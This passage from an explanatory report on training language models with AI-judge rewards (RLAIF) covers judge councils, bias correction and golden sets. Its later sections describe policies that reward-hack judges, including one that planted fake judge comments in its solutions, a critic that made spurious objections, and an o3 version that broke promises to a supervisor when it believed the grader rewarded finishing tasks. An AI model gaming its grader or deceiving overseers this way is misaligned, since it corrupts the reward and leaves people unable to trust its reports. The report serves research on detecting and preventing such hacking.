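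Lee and colleagues also tried a direct version, in which the judge scores every new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 50%, 8 a probability of 30% and 9 a probability of 20%, the average is 7.7, which the program then rescales.

### The training objective

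Training looks for the policy that maximises:

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The average covers many prompts and the policy's answers to them. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from a frozen copy of the starting model. For each answer the policy writes, the program divides the answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model, then takes the logarithm. KL is the average of these logarithms. It is zero if the two models behave identically. An answer that has become eight times as likely contributes ln 8, or about 2.1. The constant β sets how much reward the policy must gain to offset a given amount of drift.

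Developers include the penalty because the reward is only an estimate of quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that a reward can be accurate on ordinary answers and still fail in training, because training pushes the policy toward the answers with the highest rewards, including those that the judge overrates. Exploiting such errors is called reward hacking. The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, so most of its answers stay similar to ones on which developers have tested the reward.

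The objective has an exact solution, which *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses in its method. Under the best policy, each answer's probability is its original probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose a short answer and a long one are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the judge gives the long one 0.1 more reward. With β = 0.1, the best policy writes the long answer 73% of the time. With β = 0.02, it does so 99% of the time. A slight but consistent preference in the judge can therefore make the policy strongly favor one kind of answer.

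### Constitutional AI and the comparison with human feedback

RLAIF grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which follows the same steps with people as the judges. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, introduced the AI version as a way to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label any answers as harmful. In place of those labels, the researchers wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution.

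"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes the first RLAIF system. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful requests, and a new model learned from the revisions. The new model then wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts, and a judge chose the less harmful one according to a principle drawn at random. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The reward model learned from these verdicts and from 135,296 human judgments of helpfulness, so the system still relied on people for one of its two goals.

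Crowdworkers judged the resulting model more harmless than one trained entirely on human labels. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the human labels came from a period when workers rewarded evasive answers, while the workers who compared the finished models had instructions to prefer answers that engaged with the request.

Using 16 principles resembles a council made of one model with several prompts, but each pair of answers received only one verdict. The averaging happened as the reward model learned from many pairs. Bai and colleagues report that using 16 principles made the reward model's scores more robust than using a single principle, though they based this on a qualitative impression.

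Lee and colleagues, at Google, then compared RLAIF directly with RLHF. A large model judged answers for a much smaller policy, and people evaluated the results:

| Human evaluation | RLAIF | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Answers rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

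When evaluators compared RLAIF and RLHF directly, they chose RLAIF's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful answers 52% of the time. Both methods produced longer summaries than the starting model, which probably helped them. After an adjustment for length, their win rates against that model on summaries fell to 59% for RLAIF and 61% for RLHF, but remained about equal.

A judge the same size as the policy was enough to improve it. When a reward model was trained on that judge's verdicts, people preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. When the judge scored the summaries directly, the figure rose to 74%. For helpful dialogue, the direct judge was the same model that the policy started from, and people still preferred the trained policy 66% of the time, so the model could evidently recognise better answers than it usually wrote.

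A judge and a policy with the same origin may also share blind spots. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that safeguards that always fail together protect no better than one.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a judge's agreement with people predicts how useful it is for training. With a simple prompt, the judge matched human preferences on 76.1% of pairs of summaries. With detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning, it matched 78.0%. Evaluators preferred the policy trained with the detailed prompt 59% of the time, so a small gain in the judge's agreement with people may matter in training. But the reward model trained on the simple prompt's labels agreed with people more often (77.9%) than the one trained on the detailed prompt's labels (74.2%). Two policies are too few to show whether the judge's agreement or the reward model's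 agreement better predicts the quality of the policy.

### AI judges as rewards in 2025 and 2026

RLAIF has since become a standard method, mainly because it is cheap. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates that one human preference costs about $1 to $10 or more, and one AI preference less than a cent. For mathematics and programming, developers often need neither kind of preference, because a program can check the answer or run the code.

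Rubrics extend this approach to tasks that a simple program can't check. For each prompt, an LLM writes a list of weighted criteria (7 to 20 for a science question, for example), and a judge uses them to score the policy's answers. This is much like the DistressBench panel marking replies against yes/no criteria, except that here the scores are used to train the model that wrote the answers.

Some developers train the judge too. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter policy it would later score. The judge writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. Policies trained this way did better than those trained with a conventional reward model or a rule-based checker. The method worked best when the judge was much stronger than the policy and had been trained on the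 policy's own answers.

Another of their experiments suggests how much a judge's mistakes can harm training. LLMs compared a policy's answers to difficult mathematical problems with the correct answers, and their verdicts served as rewards. Before training, the policy's average score on a set of benchmarks was 13.3. Training with a judge that had agreed with people on 95% of 168 test cases raised the score to 31.8, while training with one that had agreed on 83% lowered it to 9.5. In those test cases, about 3% of the answers the better judge accepted were wrong, compared with 17% for the weaker judge.

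However, agreement with people on the test cases only partly explained the training results. A rule-based checker agreed with people on only 6% of these cases, yet training with it raised the score to 16.3. The researchers had picked cases on which this checker and a strong LLM disagreed, so the 6% is a poor measure of its accuracy on ordinary answers. A golden set of unusual cases can similarly mislead a team choosing a judge for training.

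### Measurement and training compared

RLAIF uses a judge's verdicts to train the system the judge evaluates, so a council that only measures a classifier is not RLAIF, even if it uses the same models and prompts as an RLAIF judge.

| | Council that checks a classifier | Judge in RLAIF |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge sees | A comment, with or without the classifier's label | A prompt, the policy's answers and written principles |
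| Where the verdict goes | An accuracy estimate or a list of labels to review | A reward, directly or through a reward model |
| Whether the judged system changes | No, unless people act on the results | Yes, throughout training |
| What the golden set is for | Measuring the council's errors and correcting its estimate | Choosing the judge, correcting biased rewards and testing the trained policy |
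| What a wrong acceptance costs | One mistake goes unnoticed and the estimate becomes less accurate | The policy becomes more likely to repeat the mistake |

In RLAIF the policy's answers change during training, so a golden set built from its early answers gradually stops representing what the judge sees.

### Cases in between

Many teams use a council to improve a classifier without any reinforcement learning. The council's verdicts then create selection pressure towards accurate versions of the classifier, but also towards versions whose mistakes the council misses. This pressure grows with the number of alternatives being compared and with how closely the system follows the verdicts.

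**Rewriting a prompt until the council approves.** If the classifier is itself an LLM, a team can change its instructions and run the council again. Suppose the classifier in the running example is 90% accurate and the council accepts 89% of its labels. A new prompt makes the classifier misread sarcasm more as the council does. Its accuracy falls to 88%, but the council now accepts 60% of its wrong labels instead of 20%. If the council still accepts 97% of the correct ones, its overall acceptance rate rises to about 93%. A team choosing by acceptance rate would adopt the worse prompt. A person who tries three or four prompts is unlikely to end up with a much worse one this way, but a program that tries thousands might.

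**Choosing a checkpoint by council score.** A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Aggarwal and colleagues saved one every 50 steps for up to 1,000 steps, or up to 20 in all. The council's errors are more likely to determine which candidate scores highest among 20 checkpoints than among a few rewritten prompts. Lee and colleagues limited this risk by having an LLM judge compare only four promising checkpoints and by reading about a dozen examples themselves before choosing one.

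In supervised learning from AI labels, the council labels thousands of comments and the classifier learns to reproduce those labels. The council's verdicts then shape the classifier itself, rather than only helping developers choose between finished versions. If the council always labels reclaimed slurs as toxic, the classifier will learn to do so too. But the council labels the comments before training and doesn't judge the classifier's outputs during it, so training can't lead the classifier to new ways of getting the council's approval.

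Rejection sampling is closer to RLAIF. A model writes several answers to each prompt, people or another model pick the best, and the first model trains on the chosen answers as if they were correct examples (Patel, 2025, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*). The judge tends to pick answers that it overrates. If all the answers are equally good and the judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the winner of two answers is overrated by 0.6 points on average, and the winner of 16 by 1.8 points.

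**Using council verdicts as the reward** is RLAIF with a council in place of a single judge. The verdicts are used to update the policy, which then generates new answers for the council to judge, so a mistake that earns reward becomes more common and can earn reward again. Aggarwal and colleagues' policy generated eight answers to each of 32 prompts at every step, or about a quarter of a million answers over 1,000 steps.

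A classifier with two labels has less room to exploit a council than a chatbot does. If the council labels each comment without seeing the classifier's label and rewards the classifier for matching, the classifier earns the most reward by copying the council. RLAIF and supervised learning on council labels then have the same goal, and neither would push the classifier to be more accurate than the council. The risk of exploitation increases if the classifier also writes an explanation that the judges read, because it could learn to write convincing explanations for wrong labels.

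In all these cases, a team needs fresh golden items to measure the final classifier, because selection has changed which mistakes it makes.

### Noise and bias in AI feedback

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the rule of thumb that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI preference data is "low-noise and high-bias". Noise is random variation, as when tired annotators click the wrong button or two people have different tastes. Bias is error in a consistent direction, as when a judge regularly prefers longer answers.

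Human labels are sometimes systematically biased. Bai and colleagues' human labels favoured evasive answers. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained models on human preferences inferred from Reddit scores, and the results were worse than with no training. Reddit scores partly reflect humour and visibility, which affect them consistently rather than randomly.

Averaging works on noise but not on shared bias. If every verdict contains the same bias b and independent noise with standard deviation σ, the typical error of an average of k verdicts is:

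√(b² + σ²/k)

Suppose a judge scores answers out of 10, with a bias of 1 point and noise of 2 points. The typical error is 2.2 points for one verdict, 1.4 for the average of four and 1.1 for the average of 16. Averaging more verdicts cannot bring the error below the 1-point bias. A council of different models can also average out biases that differ between its members, but any bias they all share remains, just as shared errors limit the accuracy of a majority vote.

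Bias also does more lasting harm in training than random errors do, because it pushes the policy the same way at each update. Random errors in fresh verdicts largely cancel out over thousands of updates. If a reward model is used, however, noise in its training labels can leave it with fixed errors, which the policy can exploit as it would a bias.

Lee and colleagues found that an average of several verdicts can agree with people less often than a single verdict does. A single verdict at temperature 0, the least random setting, agreed with people on 78.0% of pairs of summaries. Averaging 16 verdicts gave 76.2% agreement at a temperature of 0.3 and 72.8% at 1.0. Using four verdicts instead of 16 changed the results by at most 0.4 points, so noise left after averaging can't explain much of the loss. The researchers suspect that the higher temperatures led to poorer reasoning, which averaging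 did not fix.

Banerjee and colleagues collected 32 verdicts for each pair of AI-written answers and used the majority as the label. On average, 92% of the verdicts on helpfulness and 88% of those on summaries matched the majority, so more votes would rarely have changed a label. The researchers point out that this consistency doesn't show that a judge reflects human preferences. Judging made up almost 99% of the cost of the helpfulness data, but each pair still cost only about one cent, compared with an estimated $1.30 for a human-labelled pair.

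They then trained three models on data from each source, using a method that learns directly from fixed preference pairs. Most of the benefit from the AI-labelled data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which results levelled off or declined. The best human-labelled helpfulness data helped little at that budget but kept improving the models, and at $13,000 it gave better results than the AI-labelled data for two of the three models, though on summaries the human-labelled data never matched the AI-labelled data.

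This plateau could come from a biased judge or from the small model that wrote all the answers in the AI-labelled data. The evaluation may also favour AI labels, because another LLM judged the finished models and may have shared some of the first judge's preferences.

*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) avoids that circularity by comparing LLMs' preferences with how real users engaged with answers on online platforms. The LLMs consistently associated certain qualities with engaging answers, but those associations did not necessarily hold for real answers. The LLMs may have given too much weight to explicit logical presentation.

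A golden set can help remove a bias that averaging leaves in place, but adding its labels to the training data is not enough. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs, while people prefer it in 50% of similar pairs. Adding 200 human-labelled pairs to the data lowers the overall share only to 69.6%. Xia and colleagues instead have the judge label the human-labelled pairs too, and use the difference to correct the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

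corrected loss = loss on the AI-labelled pairs − (loss on the golden pairs with AI labels − loss on the golden pairs with human labels)

This is the same idea as prediction-powered inference, applied to training instead of estimating accuracy. In the example, the 200 pairs show the judge's 20-point preference for length, and the correction subtracts its effect. If the golden answers came from a different model, the method gives more weight to those the policy's starting model would likely write. In experiments on film-review sentiment, summaries and dialogue, the corrected methods beat simple mixing and nearly matched training entirely on correct labels, although some of these "correct" labels came from another model.

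## Training experiments: what happens when judges' verdicts become the reward

When a judge's verdicts serve as the reward in RLAIF, the policy's answers shift toward whatever the judge accepts. Researchers can measure the effect on tasks with known correct answers, such as mathematics problems. They train the policy on the judge's verdicts alone and use the correct answers only to track the accuracy of the policy and the judge. Several of these experiments combine verdicts from more than one source, so they also test councils.

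### Eight votes from one judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model at Google DeepMind to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself, and the model being trained started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. The researchers ran the judge eight times on each solution and used the fraction of verdicts that accepted it as the reward.

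Those eight verdicts form a council of instances of one model, and they didn't prevent reward hacking. The reward kept rising, but accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell too. That correlation is ρ in Dorner and colleagues' limit on the worth of a golden label, 1 / (1 − ρ²). If ρ dropped from 0.6 to 0.3, for example, the limit would drop from 1.56 labels to 1.10. Training a policy against a judge therefore makes the judge less useful for measuring that policy, even though the judge hasn't changed.

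The policy learned to insert fake comments from the judge or an opponent into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained them. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. All eight instances of the judge read the same solution, so a trick that worked on one usually worked on the others.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as a rise in the judge's average bias during training. Averaging more votes doesn't remove this bias. In the earlier example of a judge with 2 points of noise, if training raised the bias from 1 point to 3, the typical error of an average of eight scores would grow from 1.2 points to 3.1.

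### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues used debate as a remedy. They also trained the policy to act as a critic that wrote a short argument against each solution, and the judge read the solution and the argument before voting. If a solution earned a reward of r, the critic earned 1 − r, so it earned more by pointing out errors that the judge would otherwise miss.

With the critic, the judge's correlation with the truth stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. A policy trained on verified answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the ordinary judge and a perfect reward. The stability may matter more than the two-point gain in accuracy, because a team without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so when to stop training.

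The evidence comes from three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with verified answers. The statistical comparison of the peaks also treats several answers to the same problem as independent, so it understates the uncertainty, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Debate training used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems, so slower learning might explain some of the delay in reward hacking.

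The method also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only for rejections, and late in training it rarely did so. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to end in judge-hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the policy became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

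When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, reward hacking came sooner. With this weaker judge, letting the policy answer the critic restored accuracy almost to the level of the standard judge with a single critique. The policy also hacked the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it assessed one solution at a time.

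### Early councils of reward models

Earlier work tried to make the reward more robust by combining several reward models, rather than using a critic to change what the judge reads. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgment, so they could compare the five models' scores with a "true" reward. They also tested the method with 25% of the preference labels reversed, to imitate disagreement among people.

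They combined the five scores in three ways. Suppose the models give an answer 8, 8, 8, 8 and 2:

- The average is 6.8.
- The worst-case rule takes the lowest score, 2. It resembles a council that must be unanimous to accept an answer.
- The uncertainty-weighted rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. The variance here is 5.76, so with a multiplier of 0.5 the score is 3.9.

When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules kept the true reward from declining, but the plain average did not when some labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced reward hacking, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating reward hacking took a penalty 20 times as large, which made the policy noticeably worse.

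Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and built five reward models from each. Within each task and model size, the 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when the researchers trained a policy against one of them, the reward models increasingly disagreed about the policy's answers. Similar accuracy on ordinary data therefore did not show how the reward models would score the trained policy's answers.

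This disagreement made ensembles useful. In one test on summaries, a larger reward model compared chosen summaries with ordinary ones. It scored the chosen summary higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had picked it, 87.3% when an ensemble built from one language model had, and 90% when an ensemble built from five had. More diverse members helped, as they do in councils that validate outputs.

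But the members also shared preferences that the policy could exploit. About 8% of the chatbot answers in the preference data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length, except when the goal was factual accuracy, where they became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models scored these changes as improvements, so penalising disagreement would have had little effect. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can signal uncertainty about borderline answers but often underestimate it for answers far from their training data. Later work, which *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews, reduced the computing resources ensembles need by sharing most of the model between members or averaging their parameters, and also looked for more diverse members.

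### Five judges with the same doubt

LLM judges from different companies may still share preferences. Yue and Vance (2026) tested a council of such judges as part of *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, a study with 814 training runs. Two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering gave a higher average reward than "I don't know" only if the model was right more than half the time.

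With its ordinary settings, the main judge, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore made the judge stricter, until it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. At that setting, it rejected many answers to which it assigned a very high probability of being correct. For example, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a 96% chance of being correct and the threshold was above 98%.

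Among its 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, and the strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it could name before, but named nearly all present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama still gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused to name.

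To test the cause, Yue and Vance used a more lenient reward, which accepted about as many answers as the answer key did, and set its verdicts on those 12 answers by hand. Llama refused 5% of the new questions about the capitals of former states when all 12 answers were accepted, and 90% when all 12 were rejected.

The problem did not show in the overall figures. Across all new questions, models trained by strict judges refused 25.5 of every 100 despite knowing the answer, compared with 26.6 for models that were trained with random rejections and abstained equally often. The strict judges had changed which known questions the models refused, but hardly changed how many.

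The council consisted of five judges of similar size from different developers, and it accepted an answer if at least three of them did. The researchers adjusted the judges' thresholds so that the council, like the single judge, accepted 35% of the untrained model's answers. They collected the council's verdicts once, before training, and used them as a fixed answer key. The table compares the effect of this reward with that of others.

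| Source of the reward | Correct former-state answers rejected in training (Qwen / Llama) | Known former-state capitals refused afterwards (Qwen / Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0 / 0 of 12 | 0% / 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, strict | 12 / 11 of 12 | 82% / 98% |
| Three other single judges, strict | 7–10 / 8–10 of 12 | 53–64% / 89–94% |
| Majority of five judges, strict | 11 / 10 of 12 | 85% / 95% |

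The council was better than any of its members at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but training on its verdicts did about as much damage as training on those of the worst single judge. The judges often rejected the same correct answers. When one of the four main judges rejected a correct answer in this dataset, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. Fixing the verdicts in advance doesn't explain the damage, because a single judge had the same effect on Qwen whether its verdicts were fixed or collected during training.

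A less strict council might have done less damage to the models. When Yue and Vance let the council accept as many wrong answers as single judges did at a looser setting, it rejected two and four of the 12 former-state answers, compared with four to eight for the single judges. They didn't train a model with this version, but in their other runs, models trained with judges that rejected two or fewer of the 12 lost at most 12% of the capitals.

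*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of models that operate computer screens, describes a system that requires unanimous votes so that it accepts fewer wrong outputs. But this stricter rule also rejects more correct outputs, and Yue and Vance's results show that such rejections can spread to a whole category.

Wrong acceptances spread less in their experiments. If a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy usually memorised it for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. A preference for a form of answer did spread. For example, rewarding long answers made answers to new questions longer. This fits Kenton and colleagues' results, where the policy learned a persuasive style it could use on any problem. In both studies, the errors that spread followed a pattern the policy could recognise in new questions or answers.

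Yue and Vance proposed forming the council from the model itself. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question and treated an answer as correct if at least 20 samples agreed on it. This reward needed no judge, and models trained with it scored almost as well as those trained on the answer key. Qwen refused only 9% of the questions about capitals of former states, and Llama refused 11%. The method worked less well when a model was often confidently wrong, so setting the required level of agreement still takes some labelled questions.

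The votes must be cast before training begins. In an experiment from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its current answers. It eventually answered "0" to unrelated science problems, even when its own reasoning had reached the correct result. It received the full reward because all its answers agreed.

### How a judge's error rates change

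The statistical corrections described earlier depend on a council's sensitivity and false-acceptance rate. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how the latter changes when a policy trains against a judge. The policies were two small Qwen models that solved school mathematics problems. The judges read each solution without knowing the correct answer. Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions, then kept that threshold fixed. These are the results for the smaller policy and five of its judges:

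| Judge | False-acceptance rate before training | False-acceptance rate late in training | Policy's accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 33% → 21% |

The accepted errors often looked like ordinary work. The 7B judge accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

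The judges don't fully explain why the smaller policy failed to improve. It made no detectable gain when Wang used correct labels as the reward either, although it didn't collapse as it did with the weakest judge. The larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points from correct labels but made no detectable gain from judges' verdicts. Wang also trained without a KL penalty, which probably made exploitation easier.

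A team that kept using the error rates measured before training could badly overestimate the policy's accuracy. Suppose the 7B judge still accepts 80% of correct solutions. If the policy is right 33% of the time and the judge accepts 47% of its wrong solutions, the judge accepts about 58% overall. The correction formula with the old false-acceptance rate of 16% would then estimate the policy's accuracy at about 65%, nearly twice the true figure. With the 3B judge, the same calculation gives 108%, an impossible accuracy that would alert the team to the problem.

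The false-acceptance rate can rise quickly. Against the 3B judge, it rose halfway from its starting level to 100% in about 26 training steps, or fewer than 1,700 solutions at 64 per step.

Judges that were better at separating right from wrong solutions before training were generally fooled less. The correlation was −0.69 across 12 policy-judge pairs, but the confidence interval was wide, from −0.94 to −0.14. However, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that a judge's accuracy on fixed tests did not predict whether a policy would exploit it. Choosing an accurate judge is therefore sensible, but the judge still needs to be checked during training.

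### Models that follow the grader

Training may also change what a model tries to achieve. A model that aims to do the task behaves the same as one that aims to satisfy its grader, as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these aims in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

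The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of each version on invented documents such as articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced coding tasks they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the influence of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Tests with harmless choices of coding style showed a similar trend on average, though its strength varied between tests.

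The results come from one training run and mostly from coding tasks. The reward came from an automated grader, which need not be an LLM judge or a council. The invented documents may also have favoured one side in ways the researchers didn't notice. Still, the study suggests a limit to validation with a golden set. If a model has learned to follow its grader, golden items on which the council and the experts agree won't reveal it. Items on which they disagree are more useful, because the model's answers show whose judgment it follows.

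### Keeping the golden set current

In Wang's experiment, only the answers changed while the judges and thresholds stayed the same, yet the error rates measured before training no longer applied. The direct way to check whether the council is still valid is therefore to have experts label current outputs.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to keep a reward accurate during training. Developers can update the reward with new labels on the current policy's answers, but this is expensive. They can use a KL penalty, but this also limits what the policy can learn. The paper's own method, gradient regularization, steers the policy away from parameter settings where a small change would sharply change the reward. The idea is that many judge errors are narrow, such as a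 high score for a wrong answer in one particular format.

In one run by Ackermann and colleagues, the policy hacked an LLM judge even though the judge could see the correct answers, and gradient regularization prevented the hacking. But they don't show that the method helps with broad errors, such as a general preference for long answers. A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent broad errors, since Yue and Vance used one in the runs where Llama stopped naming former-state capitals. Neither method removes the need for new labels.

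Checking for a change may take fewer labels than estimating accuracy from scratch. The new prompt from the previous section made the classifier less accurate but raised the council's acceptance rate. With that prompt, the share of errors among accepted labels would rise from about 2% to 8%. If experts read 100 randomly chosen accepted labels, six or more errors would be a clear warning. They would find that many about 80% of the time with the new prompt, but only 2–3% of the time if the error rate hadn't changed.

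These labels should come from the newest version of the classifier and include enough items from each important category. Yue and Vance recommend checking the judge before training too, by counting how often it rejects reliable answers in each category.

### A classifier tuned against its council

None of these experiments trained an ordinary classifier on the verdicts of a council that also validated it. The closest is Yue and Vance's test with five judges, which collected the verdicts first and then treated them as correct, as a team does when it trains a classifier on council labels. Suppose a council wrongly marks most harmless comments in one dialect as toxic. The classifier could learn to flag nearly all comments in that dialect. If they make up 2% of the traffic and the classifier's error rate on them rises from 5% to 95%, its overall accuracy falls by only 1.8 percentage points. The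 council would approve most of the new mistakes, so the share of outputs it accepts might not fall at all.

However, Yue and Vance's models could abstain, and they learned from rewards rather than labelled examples. A classifier that must choose a label may be less likely to extend a mistake to a whole category. The experiment shows that a shared doubt can spread in this way, but not how often it does so with toxicity labels.

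The evidence from Kenton and colleagues and from Wang applies less directly to classifiers. Their policies wrote solutions, and some learned to write in ways that persuaded the judge. A classifier could do that only if it also wrote explanations for the judges to read. A team could then hide the explanations from some judges and compare their verdicts with the other judges' verdicts.

Højmark and colleagues' results are relevant mainly when the classifier is itself a large model trained by reinforcement learning, because a small classifier that maps words to labels has no beliefs about a grader.

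There is less evidence on what happens when a team only rewrites a classifier's prompt. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) studies prompts optimised against flawed rewards. In one test, some multiple-choice questions include a hint, and the hinted answer earns the reward even if it is wrong. The researchers separately record whether the answer is correct. A team can similarly score each new prompt both with the council and on expert-labelled items, and treat a growing gap between the two scores as a warning. The team can also read the prompt, since an instruction that raises the council's score but contradicts the labelling policy may be easy to spot.
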